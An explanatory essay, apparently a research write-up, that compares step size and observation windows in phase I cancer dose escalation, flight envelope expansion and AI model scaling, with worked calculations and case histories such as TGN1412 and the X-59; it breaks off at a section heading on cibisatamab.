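# The cost of small escalation steps in drug trials, flight testing and AI scaling

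## What is staged escalation, and who pays for each step?

Staged escalation is the practice of raising a dose, a flight condition or a model's capability in steps, with a check before each new one. Cancer researchers use it to find out how much of a new drug patients can tolerate, and flight test teams use it to find out how fast and how hard a new aircraft can safely fly. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) follow a looser version when they move from one model to a more capable one. The main settings are the step size and the observation window. The step size is how much larger one stage is than the last, and the observation window is how long testers watch for harm after one step before they allow the next. An overshoot is a step that goes beyond the level testers would have judged acceptable.

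Testers start low because they do not know where the dangerous level lies, and starting too high can injure someone before anyone has learned much. Starting too low wastes time, but they can still go up. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013) add in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* that if every dose in a trial proves too toxic, the investigators cannot even be sure that a safe dose exists.

Staged escalation rests on the assumptions that harm grows with the level, appears within the observation window, and produces some warning signs before it becomes serious. Where one of these assumptions fails, small steps provide less safety than they seem to.

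### A first-in-human cancer trial

A new cancer drug is usually first given to people in a phase I trial, whose main purpose is to find a dose for later trials. The patients typically have late-stage disease that other treatments have failed to control. At this point, investigators know about the drug's toxicity only from laboratory and animal studies. The usual starting dose is one tenth of the LD10, the dose that kills 10 percent of animals, in the most sensitive species tested, according to *Accelerated Titration Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials in Oncology*. The trial described in *Clinical aspects of a phase I trial of 5,6-dimethylxanthenone-4-acetic acid (DMXAA)*, a drug that acts on blood vessels, followed this convention, starting at 6 milligrams per square metre of body surface, one tenth of the LD10 in mice. For some other drugs, developers start even lower, at the minimum anticipated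 biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose they expect to have any biological effect in humans.

The patients treated at one dose level form a cohort. Investigators watch each cohort for dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs), which are side effects severe enough to count against raising the dose. Each trial lists its own DLTs in advance. In the DMXAA trial, the list included a platelet count below 25 billion per litre of blood and moderate nerve damage, but not hair loss or nausea. The observation window normally lasts one course of treatment, and no further patients enter until it ends. Side effects that build up over several courses therefore tend to appear too late to influence the decision.

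What happens next depends on a rule known as the 3+3 design. Simon and colleagues give the standard version, which begins with three patients at a dose:

- If none of the three has a DLT, the next three patients receive the next higher dose.
- If one of the three has a DLT, three more patients receive the same dose. Should the total stay at one in six, the next cohort moves up. Should it reach two or more in six, the dose is too high.
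- If two or more of the first three have a DLT, the dose is too high.

If a dose proves too toxic, investigators go back one level and treat three more patients there, unless six have already received that lower dose. The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the highest dose studied at which fewer than 33 percent of patients had a DLT. Jaki and colleagues describe a version of the rule in which the trial stops at the first dose that is too toxic, although many trials allow a step back down. Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu (2009), in *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials*, note that European and Japanese investigators use "MTD" for the first dose level that is too toxic and recommend the level below, whereas American investigators use it for the dose they recommend. The difference is mostly one of labels, but it can mislead anyone comparing trials.

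The rule is easy to follow and needs no statistician, which may explain why it is so common. Jaki and colleagues cite a count in which 96.7 percent of phase I cancer trials published in 2007 and 2008 used it. But it gives only a crude estimate of how toxic a dose is. When one of three patients has a DLT, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.8 to 90.6 percent. If a dose causes DLTs in a fraction *p* of patients, it passes either with no DLT among the first three, which has probability (1 − *p*)³, or with exactly one among the first three and none among the next three, which has probability 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × (1 − *p*)³. A dose that causes DLTs in half of all patients will therefore pass about 17 percent of the time, and one that causes them in a tenth of patients will fail about 9 percent of the time. This is a reason to take modest steps, since a team that has passed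 an unsafe dose by luck will do more harm if it then doubles the dose.

The 3+3 design determines when to raise the dose, but not by how much. The size of each increase traditionally follows the modified Fibonacci series, in which the dose rises by 100 percent at the first step, then by 67, 50 and 40 percent, and by 33 percent at every step after that. Applied strictly to the DMXAA starting dose, the series would give 12, 20, 30, 42 and 56 milligrams per square metre. The largest percentage increases come at the lowest doses, where toxicity seems least likely. It takes six steps to pass ten times the starting dose.

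Actual trials follow the series only roughly. Penel and Kramar (2012), in *What does a modified-Fibonacci dose-escalation actually correspond to?*, reviewed 81 trials based on it and found median steps of 100 percent, then 50, then about 33 percent for most of the later levels, with wide variation. Their textbook version of the series leaves out the 40 percent step. They recommended that researchers drop the term "modified Fibonacci" and report the doses instead. Until the first signs of toxicity, accelerated titration designs treat one patient per dose level instead of three, and often double the dose between levels instead of following the series.

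### Opening a flight envelope

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which a crew may fly it. Engineers first clear a small envelope for a new aircraft by calculation and ground tests, and the test team then enlarges it in flight. The team works through test points, each a planned flight condition and manoeuvre at which it takes data. Build-up means ordering the test points from lower to higher expected risk.

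Airspeed in flight testing is the simplest example. At high speed, the air can make a wing or tail vibrate more and more strongly, often until the structure breaks. Engineers call this flutter. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) recounts that in the early years of aviation, crews flew a new aircraft to its maximum speed to show that it was stable. In 1935, the German engineer Von Schlippe introduced a staged method. He shook the structure at progressively higher speeds and plotted how strongly it responded, so that a steep rise would warn of flutter. The method worked on several aircraft until 1938, when a Junkers JU90 fluttered and crashed during tests. The checks at each stage had missed the danger, probably because the equipment for shaking the structure and measuring its response was poor.

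The later procedure follows the same logic as Von Schlippe's. The pilot holds a steady speed at the first test point while a shaker, or a sharp movement of the controls, sets the structure vibrating. Engineers measure the damping, which is how quickly the vibration dies away. They plot damping against airspeed, extend the trend to the next planned speed, and clear the pilot for that speed only if the predicted damping is still adequate. In tests of a KC-135 tanker fitted with winglets, damping fell steadily as the aircraft went faster, and the engineers stopped when it was no longer safe to continue.

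Kehoe attributes that success mainly to the gradual decline in damping. But stability can also vanish within a few knots, and accelerating from one test point to the next is the most hazardous part, because engineers are then watching raw sensor traces without a full analysis. Smaller speed steps shorten each acceleration and reduce how far the team has to extrapolate, but an abrupt loss of stability between two points may still come without warning.

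Flight test programmes also include longer pauses, which Hashii and Thompson call "stop and consider" points in *Best Practices for Training the Structures Flight Test Engineer*. One comes, for instance, after a team has tested the structure to 80 percent of its design load limit and before it goes to 100 percent. They argue that for loads and flutter, the risk tends to rise toward the edges of the envelope, where margins are thinner and manoeuvres harder. In their survey of 26 serious flight test accidents, none of those with a structural cause happened within the first 40 flights. This fits their argument, though the sample is small and the survey does not show how many flights took place at each stage.

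A current example is NASA's X-59, an experimental aircraft designed to fly faster than sound without a loud boom. It first flew at 230 miles per hour and 12,000 feet (NASA, 2026). By mid-April 2026 it had reached about Mach 0.95, or 95 percent of the speed of sound, at 43,000 feet. Lockheed Martin's *X-59 is Soaring Through Envelope Expansion* (2026) reports that this took nine flights and ten hours in the air. The team also returned to lower altitudes and speeds to gather more data, and reviewed its progress in late May before starting supersonic flights (NASA, 2026). Ryan's *NASA X-59 Makes First Supersonic Flight* (2026) reports that the aircraft reached Mach 1.1 in early June. On June 12 it flew at its target of Mach 1.4 and 55,000 feet (Scientific American, 2026). The observation window in flight testing can therefore be the few minutes it takes to analyse one test point, or a review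 between blocks of flights.

### Steps between AI models

For AI models, a step is a scaling increment, meaning the gain in training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) or in measured capability from one model to the next. The check is a set of tests for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, plus whatever the developer learns from watching the model in use. The observation window is the wait before the developer trains or releases a stronger model, and some proposals for pacing AI development would set a minimum for it. The analogy with a dose is loose because a developer chooses the compute but can't know the resulting model's capabilities in advance, as an investigator knows the number of milligrams the next cohort will receive.

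### Who bears the cost

When a cancer trial raises the dose in small steps, many patients in the early cohorts receive a subtherapeutic dose, one thought too low to have a useful effect on the disease. Le Tourneau and colleagues count this as a main drawback of the 3+3 design, which takes so many steps that a large share of patients get low doses and few get a dose near the one the trial ends up recommending. The usual rules also forbid raising a patient's own dose in later courses, so someone who enters at a low level stays there. Simon and colleagues, who set out to reduce this undertreatment, note that most phase I patients would not have benefited even at the maximum tolerated dose, so a low dose usually deprives a patient of only a small chance of benefit. Extra dose levels also add months to the trial, which the sponsor pays for. If the drug turns out to work, patients outside the trial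 wait longer for it.

A large step first puts the next cohort at risk of severe, irreversible or fatal toxicity. It can also harm later patients. Jaki and colleagues give the example of a trial with widely spaced doses, in which the lower doses carry very little risk, the upper ones are toxic to almost everyone, and none has a toxicity rate close to the acceptable level. Investigators would then have to take forward a poorly chosen dose or go back and test the doses in between.

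Under the 3+3 rule, a severe side effect changes the next decision, but a tumour that grows while the patient is on a tenth of a useful dose does not. This makes undertreatment easy to overlook, though not necessarily the greater harm.

In flight testing, small steps mainly use up the programme's money and time, and whoever is waiting for the aircraft waits longer. Clearing the basic envelope of the F-14 fighter took 489 separate shaker runs, by Kehoe's account, and the Gulfstream III business jet needed 177. Small steps may also add a little to the crew's risk, since each extra test point near the edge of the envelope exposes them to danger again. Hashii and Thompson warn that too many repeated manoeuvres tire and frustrate pilots and make accidental overloads more likely. If a step is too large, the crew can be killed and people on the ground may be in danger. The programme can also lose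 the aircraft and far more time than it hoped to save, so managers have a financial reason to hesitate before skipping test points.

With AI models, small steps make people wait longer for the benefits of a stronger model, some of which, in medicine for example, could matter a great deal. The developer gives up revenue and may lose ground to a faster rival. A step that is too large can hurt the developer through liability and lost trust, but much of the damage may fall on people with no connection to the company, such as the victims of a cyberattack that the model carried out or made easier. Unlike Phase I patients, who consent to their risk, and test pilots, who accept theirs as part of the job, these people have not agreed to any risk. One developer's caution protects them less if a competitor takes the large step anyway, because they then face much the same danger.

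## How does step size set the cost and the danger of an escalation?

Investigators usually raise doses by percentages, so the number of steps depends on the ratio between the starting dose and the limit. If each dose is *r* times the last, the dose after *n* steps is *r*ⁿ times the starting dose. Setting that equal to the ratio of limit to start, and taking logarithms, gives

*n* = ln(limit / start) / ln(*r*),

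rounded up to a whole number. Multiplying *n* by the observation window gives the time needed to reach the limit, and multiplying it by the cohort size gives the number of patients treated on the way.

Suppose the limit is 100 times the starting dose, the window is four weeks, each cohort enrols at once and nobody has a DLT on the way up. With steps of 40 percent, *n* is 4.61 / 0.336, or 13.7, so the trial needs 14 escalations. With doubling, *n* is 4.61 / 0.693, or 6.6, so it needs 7. The modified Fibonacci series has no single ratio, but its first four steps multiply the dose by about 7, and ten more steps of 33 percent take the dose past 100 times its starting level, for a total of 14 escalations.

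| Step size | Escalations | Patients treated below the limit, in cohorts of three | The same, in cohorts of one | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 14 | 42 | 14 | 56 |
| Modified Fibonacci | 14 | 42 | 14 | 56 |
| Doubling | 7 | 21 | 7 | 28 |

Very small steps require many more escalations. Cutting the step from 40 to 20 percent adds twelve, while tripling at each step instead of doubling saves only two.

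Real cohorts take longer than four weeks, because investigators also have to find patients and review results. Jessen, Cornwell and colleagues (2023), in *An IQ consortium analysis of starting dose selection*, collected data on 92 cancer drugs from 12 companies and found an average of 9.3 weeks per cohort. At that pace, the 14 cohorts would take two and a half years and the 7 cohorts about 15 months.

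It is unusual for the maximum tolerated dose to be a hundred times the starting dose. In the 84 trials of targeted cancer drugs reviewed in *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* (2012), it was on average 9 times the starting dose under the 3+3 design and 22 times under accelerated titration, though the highest ratios were 100 and 216. Over a ninefold range, doubling takes four escalations and the modified Fibonacci series takes five, so doubling saves only one. Penel and Kramar found a median of five dose levels per trial. An older review of 25 drugs, *Evaluation of rodent-only toxicology for early clinical trials with novel cancer therapeutics* (1999), found a median of eight, but one drug, clomesone, needed 19. Small steps are therefore a serious burden mainly for drugs whose starting dose turns out to be much too low, and nobody can identify those drugs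 in advance.

### How far a step can overshoot

If a cohort's dose is just below the limit, the next dose can be almost *r* times the limit. With 40 percent steps, that is almost 40 percent above the limit, and with doubling it is almost twice the limit. How many patients this harms depends on how steeply toxicity rises with dose.

A simple model makes the point, again as an illustration and not as a description of any particular drug. Suppose that each patient has a tolerance, the dose above which that patient would have a DLT, and that the logarithms of these tolerances follow a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The chance of a DLT at dose *d* is then

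Φ((ln *d* − *m*) / *s*),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Simon and colleagues used a formula of this form to simulate trials. When *s* is 0.7, about two thirds of patients have a tolerance between half and twice the median. When *s* is 0.3, patients are much more alike, and two thirds of them fall between 26 percent below the median and 35 percent above it. A small spread makes the curve steep, because most patients reach their limit at nearly the same dose.

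Multiplying the dose by *r* adds ln(*r*) / *s* to the number inside Φ. At a dose that causes DLTs in 10 percent of patients, that number is −1.28. A 40 percent step with *s* = 0.7 adds 0.48, which gives −0.80 and a DLT rate of 21 percent. The other results follow in the same way:

| Spread of tolerance (*s*) | DLT rate after a 40 percent step from the 10 percent dose | DLT rate after doubling |
|---|---|---|
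| 1.1 (shallow curve) | 16 percent | 26 percent |
| 0.7 | 21 percent | 39 percent |
| 0.3 (steep curve) | 44 percent | 85 percent |

Under the 3+3 design, a 33 percent toxicity rate is too high. By that limit, doubling the dose is acceptable on the shallow curve, but even a 40 percent step is too large on the steep one. From the dose with a 10 percent toxicity rate, the largest step that keeps the rate within 33 percent is about 150 percent when *s* is 1.1, 80 percent when it is 0.7, and 29 percent when it is 0.3.

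These spreads are all realistic. Simon and colleagues estimated the variation between patients and within the same patient for 20 actual trials. Combining the two estimates gives spreads from about 0.2 to 3, with four trials at 0.4 or less. The spread can also differ between trials of the same drug. For pyrazine diazohydroxide, it was about 0.2 in one trial and 0.65 in another that used a different dosing schedule.

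Two 40 percent steps raise the dose by a factor of 1.96, almost the same as one doubling. The smaller steps therefore protect patients only if the investigators stop at the dose in between. Under the 3+3 rule, the chance of stopping there depends on the DLT rate at that dose. With *s* = 0.7, the dose in between causes DLTs in 21 percent of patients and passes 68 percent of the time, so the extra cohort usually just delays the higher dose. With *s* = 0.3, it causes DLTs in 44 percent and passes only 25 percent of the time, so three times in four the next patients avoid a higher dose that would give most of them a severe side effect.

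On a shallow curve, small steps also make the maximum tolerated dose harder to identify, because neighbouring doses have similar DLT rates. Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics*, simulated eleven trial designs and found that all of them identified this dose much more accurately when its DLT rate was clearly different from those of its neighbours. With cohorts of three to six patients, a trial can hardly distinguish a rate of 10 percent from one of 16 percent. According to Simon and colleagues, patients vary so much that it is usually unrealistic to estimate the right dose more precisely than to within 40 percent.

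### Steepness is least known at the start

The absence of DLTs at low doses is weak evidence that the next doubling is safe. The best evidence in humans of how steep the curve is comes from the DLT rate at two or more doses, and early in a trial there are usually no DLTs. If a dose causes DLTs in 1 percent of patients, a cohort of three will show none 97 percent of the time, however steep the curve is. Doubling that dose raises the rate to 9 percent if *s* is 0.7, which is still acceptable, but to 49 percent if *s* is 0.3.

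Investigators do have animal data to help them choose a step size. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), in its *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), tells sponsors to base the size of each increase on the steepness of the toxicity curve, the uncertainty about it, and how reliably doctors can spot an adverse effect before it becomes serious or irreversible. Penel and Kramar mention a view that the modified Fibonacci series suits drugs with a steep curve in animals. But the steepness in patients varies widely. Brock, Homer and colleagues (2021), in *Is more better?*, fitted curves to 155 series of doses from 115 published papers. The DLT rate usually rose with the dose, but by very different amounts, and in some series it rose rapidly. They caution that their curves may exaggerate the rise, because investigators keep raising the dose until toxicity appears.

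The modified Fibonacci series deals with this uncertainty by making the steps smaller as the trial goes on. But it shrinks them according to how many steps the trial has taken, not how close the dose is to the limit. In the hundredfold example, the steps are down to 33 percent by the time the dose reaches 7 percent of the limit. If *s* is 0.7 and a third of patients would have a DLT at the limit, a patient's chance of a DLT at that dose is about 1 in 100,000. The trial then takes ten cautious steps, most of them at doses where the model gives little reason for caution. Over a ninefold range, the series slows down at a much more sensible point.

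The opposite mistake is to take the largest step last. In January 2016, a trial of the drug BIA 10-2474 in Rennes, France, ended with the death of a healthy volunteer. Each cohort was to take the drug daily for ten days. The dose had doubled at each step from 2.5 to 20 milligrams, but the next cohort received 50, an increase of 150 percent. An expert committee of the French medicines agency, ANSM, criticised the escalation as too abrupt at the end, when common sense would favour smaller steps. The committee also found that the drug's effect on its target enzyme went from absent to almost complete over an unusually narrow range of concentrations. From 20 milligrams upward, the amount of drug in the blood rose faster than the dose, so exposure probably rose by more than 150 percent in the last step.

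A smaller last step may not have prevented the accident. The earlier cohorts had shown no serious harm, and the first volunteer went to hospital only on the fifth day at 50 milligrams. The volunteers who fell ill had taken 250 to 300 milligrams in total, and the committee considered the total dose as one possible explanation. If the total dose did matter, a 40 percent step to 28 milligrams a day would also have taken the volunteers past 250 milligrams, on the ninth day.

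### When harm appears after the window closes

In cancer trials, the observation window is generally 28 days, according to *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* (2018). That suits traditional chemotherapy, which tends to cause its worst side effects early, but it is too short for some newer drugs. Among 576 melanoma patients who received nivolumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack tumours, the median time to the first side effects ranged from 5 weeks for the skin to 15 weeks for the kidneys.

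Late harm is common with other drugs too. Barnett, Boix and colleagues (2022), in *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities*, cite a review of 445 patients in 36 phase I trials, in which 57 percent of the severe or life-threatening side effects occurred after the first treatment cycle. Welsh, Spicer and Sarker (2018), in *Delayed adverse events in phase I trials*, found that among patients at a British centre who had a severe side effect, about 60 percent had their first one after the first cycle.

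If some DLTs occur after the observation window, a trial will underestimate a dose's toxicity by the same amount whether it reached that dose by a small step or a large one. Suppose a dose causes DLTs in 30 percent of patients, but only 43 percent of those DLTs occur within the window. The investigators will see a rate of about 13 percent. The dose will then pass the 3+3 rule 85 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent if they could see every DLT.

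Smaller steps limit how far the dose has risen by the time a late side effect appears. Suppose investigators watch each cohort for four weeks before raising the dose, and a side effect takes 15 weeks to appear. By then they will have raised the dose three more times, to 2.7 times the dose that caused it with 40 percent steps, or 8 times with doubling. Watching each cohort for longer also slows the escalation, and it gives harm more time to appear before each increase. Doubling every eight weeks takes the same 56 weeks to cover a hundredfold range as a 40 percent step every four weeks, with half as many patients. By week 15 the dose has doubled only once, and the investigators have also caught any harm that appeared in weeks five to eight. Extra time is better spent on longer observation when the main worry is late harm, and on smaller steps when harm appears quickly but the risk may rise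 steeply with dose.

Waiting six four-week cycles at each dose to look for late harm would stretch even the seven doublings to more than three years. The first cycle is also the most informative. Welsh and colleagues found that patients on combinations of chemotherapy drugs had an average of 4.7 adverse events in cycle 1 and 3.8 in the next five cycles combined. For targeted drugs, the averages were 3.0 and 2.8.

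Some designs avoid the choice by letting investigators raise the dose while they continue to follow earlier patients. One of these, the time-to-event continual reassessment method, uses a statistical model that weights patients by how much of their follow-up they have completed. A patient who has finished one of three cycles without a DLT counts as one third, while anyone who has had a DLT counts in full. Barnett and colleagues compared eight such methods in simulations, and a modified version of this one was among the two that did best on accuracy and trial length together. The EMA similarly advises investigators to review data from all earlier cohorts before each increase, so that a reaction on day 7 can still count even if the earlier decision used only 48 hours of data.

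### Four separate ways to save

Investigators can save time or patients by starting at a higher dose, treating fewer patients per cohort, raising the dose in larger steps or shortening the observation window. These changes differ in what they save and in the risks they create.

Starting at a higher dose takes less time and fewer patients. In the hundredfold example with 40 percent steps, doubling the starting dose removes two cohorts, which is six patients and eight weeks. But it puts the first cohort at greater risk, because no one yet knows how humans react to the drug. Jessen and colleagues estimated what would have happened if companies had started at the highest dose that caused no adverse effects in animals, scaled to humans and without the usual safety margin. Where this dose would have been tolerable, it would have saved an average of 2.3 cohorts, or about 21 weeks. For 12 of the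 66 drugs they could assess, or 18 percent, it would have exceeded the maximum tolerated or recommended dose. Eight of the 12 would have been within three times that maximum, and one would have been about 20 times too high. Only 7 percent would have exceeded the maximum among drugs whose developers had originally used the standard method based on animal toxicity, so it may be possible to save much of the time with less risk. The EMA accepts that, in trials with patients, starting far below the expected active dose may sometimes be inappropriate.

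Smaller cohorts require fewer patients but don't necessarily save time. Simon and colleagues point out that when eligible patients are plentiful, enrolling three takes little longer than enrolling one. Smaller cohorts also test each dose less reliably. At a dose that causes DLTs in 30 percent of patients, a single patient will show none 70 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for a cohort of three.

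Larger dose steps shorten a trial and reduce the number of patients it needs, but the risk depends on how steeply harm rises with dose. Shortening the observation window between steps saves only time, and its risk depends on how late harm appears. Proposals for a minimum wait between AI models also concern the length of this window, regardless of step size.

Because the four savings are separate, investigators can match them to the drug. If they suspect a steep curve but expect harm to show quickly, they can keep the steps small and use fewer patients by treating one at a time at the lowest doses. If they expect a shallow curve and late harm, they can double the dose at each step and watch each cohort for longer. Using all four savings at once is much riskier. In the hundredfold example, starting at ten times the dose, doubling it at each step, treating single patients and watching each for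 two weeks would cut the trial from 42 patients and 56 weeks to 4 patients and 8 weeks, but the decision to give the last dose would rest on two weeks' observation of one person.

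## How many cancer patients get doses too low to help them?

Many people with advanced cancer join a phase I trial hoping that the new drug will help them. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* points out that under the 3+3 design, the higher the eventual dose, the larger the share of participants who got a dose too low to work. These patients also give up time. Naoko Takebe of the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) told Reynolds, in *Changing the Perception of Early-Phase Cancer Clinical Trials*, that the frequent safety checks are a burden and that some patients may prefer to spend the time at home with their families.

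Nobody has an exact count of the patients whose doses are too low to help them. A review of 270 trials found that roughly half of patients received less than the recommended dose, but a lower dose can still do some good. *Dose-Levels and First Signs of Efficacy* found that, in trials that reported the dose level at which a drug first showed signs of activity, the median was the first level. These findings don't show whether the lowest doses worsen patients' outcomes.

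The complaint also depends on how much a higher dose would have helped. *Further evidence of clinical benefit* (Markman, 2008) describes a long dispute on this point. Some ethicists and doctors held that patients who expect to benefit from a phase I trial have a "therapeutic misconception", citing older trials in which fewer than 5 or 6 percent of patients responded. Markman, who worked at a large cancer centre, replied that newer data looked very different.

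### What patients stand to gain

*Early drug development in solid tumours* (Chihara, Lin and colleagues, 2022) analysed 465 phase I trials that the NCI sponsored between 2000 and 2019. Of the 13,847 patients, 93 died from what investigators judged to be at least possibly effects of the treatment. In the table below, a "response" means that a patient's tumours shrank by a set amount or disappeared.

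| Trials | Patients who responded | Patients who died from treatment |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12.2 percent | 0.7 percent |
| Started 2000–2005 | 9.6 percent | 0.7 percent |
| Started 2006–2012 | 13.1 percent | 0.6 percent |
| Started 2013–2019 | 18.0 percent | 0.7 percent |
| One drug | 3.5 percent | 0.7 percent |
| Combination of drugs | 15.8 percent | 0.7 percent |

The response rate nearly doubled while the death rate stayed flat. As drugs improve, patients on doses too low to help them miss a better chance of responding, so the same caution does more harm than it did in 2000.

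The averages probably make the typical first-in-human trial look better for patients than it is. About 70 percent of the trials included in the averages tested combinations, which often included a drug that regulators had already approved, so a patient could benefit even if the dose of the new drug was too low. First-in-human trials, where the starting dose is most uncertain, were under-represented. The single-drug figure, about five responses for each death from treatment, is likely to be closer to what patients in first-in-human trials can expect. Chihara and colleagues also knew the response of only 67 percent of patients. If none of the others responded, the overall response rate falls from 12.2 to 8.2 percent.

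Response rates also vary by type of cancer. In the trials that started between 2013 and 2019, about 28 percent of patients with lung or bladder cancer responded, but only 1.4 percent of those with pancreatic cancer. Patients with pancreatic cancer therefore lose very little from a low dose, at least as measured by tumour response.

Other hospitals report higher response rates. *Recruitment, outcomes, and toxicity trends in phase I oncology trials* (Menon, Davies and colleagues, 2021) covers 209 patients treated at one Melbourne centre between 2013 and 2018. Of those whose tumours the doctors could reassess, 22 percent responded. The rate was 16 percent among patients who received a single drug. One patient died from treatment. Half of the centre's trials included immunotherapies from a family that was already proving effective, which helps explain the better results. Only three patients had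 a dose-limiting toxicity, which implies that few were close to a toxic dose, although some newer drugs may have no clear toxic limit.

The Melbourne patients lived for a median of 8 months after joining, and 20 percent died within 90 days. Someone in that position who spends two months on an ineffective dose may not get another chance. *Contemporary Characteristics and Outcomes of Pediatric Oncology Patients* also suggests that later trials offer less hope, with a response rate of 27.6 percent in a child's first phase I trial and 9.4 percent in later ones. But children who enter a second trial are probably sicker by then, so the drop does not prove that the first trial was their best opportunity.

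Supporters of small steps can cite the low death rate as evidence that caution works, while critics can argue that it leaves room to go faster. The NCI data cannot resolve this disagreement because they do not record how each trial raised its doses, though most trials used the 3+3 design.

### TGN1412 and the fear of the first dose

Developers set especially low starting doses for drugs that activate the immune system, largely because of a 2006 trial in London. The trial tested TGN1412, an antibody that switches on T cells, the immune cells that kill infected and cancerous cells. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Six healthy volunteers received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of that dose. All six developed life-threatening cytokine release syndrome, in which immune cells flood the body with inflammatory signals, as Komatsu, Kayukawa and colleagues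 (2022) recount in *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974*.

Smaller steps could not have protected these volunteers, because the first dose was already too high. The usual calculation from animal data could not have protected them either. It starts from the "no observed adverse effect level" (NOAEL), the highest dose that causes no harm in animals. For monkeys, researchers divide the NOAEL by about 3.1 to adjust for body size, then by 10 for safety. If the NOAEL for TGN1412 is 50 milligrams per kilogram, this gives a starting dose of 1.6 milligrams per kilogram, 16 times the dose that nearly killed the volunteers.

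Regulators responded with the MABEL approach, which bases the starting dose on the smallest amount of a drug that has any effect on human cells, rather than on how much an animal can tolerate. *First in human dose calculation of a single-chain bispecific antibody targeting glioma* (Schaller, Snyder and colleagues, 2020) reports that both the EMA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommend it for highly active immunotherapies.

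### How to calculate a MABEL dose

ERY974 is a T-cell engager, an antibody that binds CD3, a protein on T cells, with one arm and glypican-3, a protein found on many liver cancers, with the other. This holds the two cells together and prompts the T cell to kill the cancer cell. Komatsu and colleagues, who work for the drug's developer, Chugai, explain how they chose a starting dose of 3 nanograms per kilogram.

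They began by mixing human blood cells with cancer cells and adding different concentrations of the drug. The effect *E* at a concentration *C* usually follows an S-shaped curve,

*E* = *E*max × *C*ʰ / (EC50ʰ + *C*ʰ),

where *E*max is the largest possible effect, EC50 is the concentration that produces half of it, and *h* sets how steep the curve is. The team defined the minimum effect as 10 percent of the maximum. Setting *E* to that value gives the concentration they needed, the EC10:

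EC10 = EC50 / 9^(1/*h*).

The answer depends on which cells and which effect the researchers measure, so they looked for the most sensitive combination. They compared three lines of cancer cells and measured T-cell activation, the release of inflammatory signals and the killing of cancer cells. Killing began at a lower concentration than the other two effects. In tests with blood cells from ten donors, the average EC10 for killing was 0.0767 nanograms per millilitre.

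Next they had to turn a concentration in a dish into a dose for a patient. They used measurements in monkeys to predict how the drug would spread through the human body and leave it. They then calculated that a dose of 4.9 nanograms per kilogram would bring the concentration in the blood just up to the EC10 at the end of a four-hour infusion.

The team also did the older calculation. Monkeys that received 1 microgram per kilogram had red skin and a raised temperature, while those that received 0.1 micrograms had no symptoms. Dividing 0.1 micrograms, or 100 nanograms, by 3.1 and then by 10 gives 3.2 nanograms per kilogram. The team chose 3.0, slightly below both results, and saw no adverse events at that dose in the trial.

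Several of these choices lower the dose. The monkey doses were ten times apart, so the true NOAEL could lie anywhere from 0.1 to nearly 1 microgram per kilogram, and the calculation uses the bottom of that range. Komatsu and colleagues call the 10 percent minimum effect conservative and note that the FDA has accepted 30 and even 50 percent for similar drugs. If *h* is 1, moving from 10 to 30 percent raises the MABEL dose 3.9-fold, which saves almost two doublings. Moving to 50 percent raises it ninefold and saves about three. The gain is smaller on a steeper curve. For ERY974, neither change would have made a difference unless the team had also set aside the monkey result, because it already gave a lower dose than the MABEL calculation.

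The estimate is also less precise than its decimals suggest. In an earlier test with the same cancer cells but only four donors, the average EC10 for killing was 0.0336 nanograms per millilitre, less than half the later figure. A dose based on that test would have been about 2 nanograms per kilogram.

### Too low for most antibodies, about right for T-cell engagers

Ten years after the TGN1412 trial, FDA scientists reviewed the starting doses of immune-activating cancer drugs. For 44 percent of the antibodies they examined, the first dose in humans was at least a hundred times lower than doses patients later received safely. The scientists concluded that developers needed better starting doses, better escalation designs or both.

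With cohorts of three, a trial treats 21 patients to cross a hundredfold gap in dose if it doubles the dose each time, and 42 if it follows the modified Fibonacci series. Some of these patients may receive a useful dose, since an antibody can work at doses far below the highest patients tolerate. But a gap this large leaves a lot of room to start at a higher dose.

The FDA scientists did not recommend returning to the older method. The starting doses they calculated from animal toxicity alone, with the usual safety margins, would have been unsafe for several of the antibodies. They also suspected that antibodies engineered to recruit other immune cells more strongly are harder for patients to tolerate. A hundredfold average gap is therefore a poor reason to raise the starting dose of any particular drug.

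Low starting doses looked much more justified in a second FDA analysis, in 2017, which covered 17 T-cell engagers. The scientists calculated the starting dose that several methods would each have given and compared it with the MTD, or with the highest dose given if the trial had found no MTD. Methods based on animal toxicity or on receptor occupancy (the share of a drug's targets that it covers) gave starting doses close to the MTD or above it. Doses that produced 10 to 30 percent of the maximum effect on cells were acceptable, and those that produced 50 percent were acceptable for all but one drug.

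The ERY974 data help explain why receptor occupancy is misleading for these drugs. Covering 10 percent of the glypican-3 on a cancer cell takes a concentration of 24 nanograms per millilitre, about 300 times the EC10 for killing. At the EC10, the drug covers only about 0.04 percent of the glypican-3. A starting dose based on 10 percent occupancy would have been about 1.5 micrograms per kilogram, higher than the dose that raised monkeys' temperatures.

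The 2017 analysis also found that patients tolerated T-cell engagers better when doctors raised the dose gradually within the same patient. This helps with undertreatment, but a dose reached this way may be unsafe as a first dose for someone else. The maximum tolerated dose of these drugs depends partly on what the patient has already received.

Some patients get doses too low to help them because the drug is too toxic, however quickly the trial escalates. *T-Cell Engagers in Acute Myeloid Leukemia* gives the example of JNJ-63709178, a T-cell engager for leukaemia. Side effects stopped investigators from reaching doses that were likely to work, and the best result was stable disease in one patient. Everyone in that trial was probably undertreated, and larger steps would only have brought on the side effects sooner.

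### The long climb of cibisatamab

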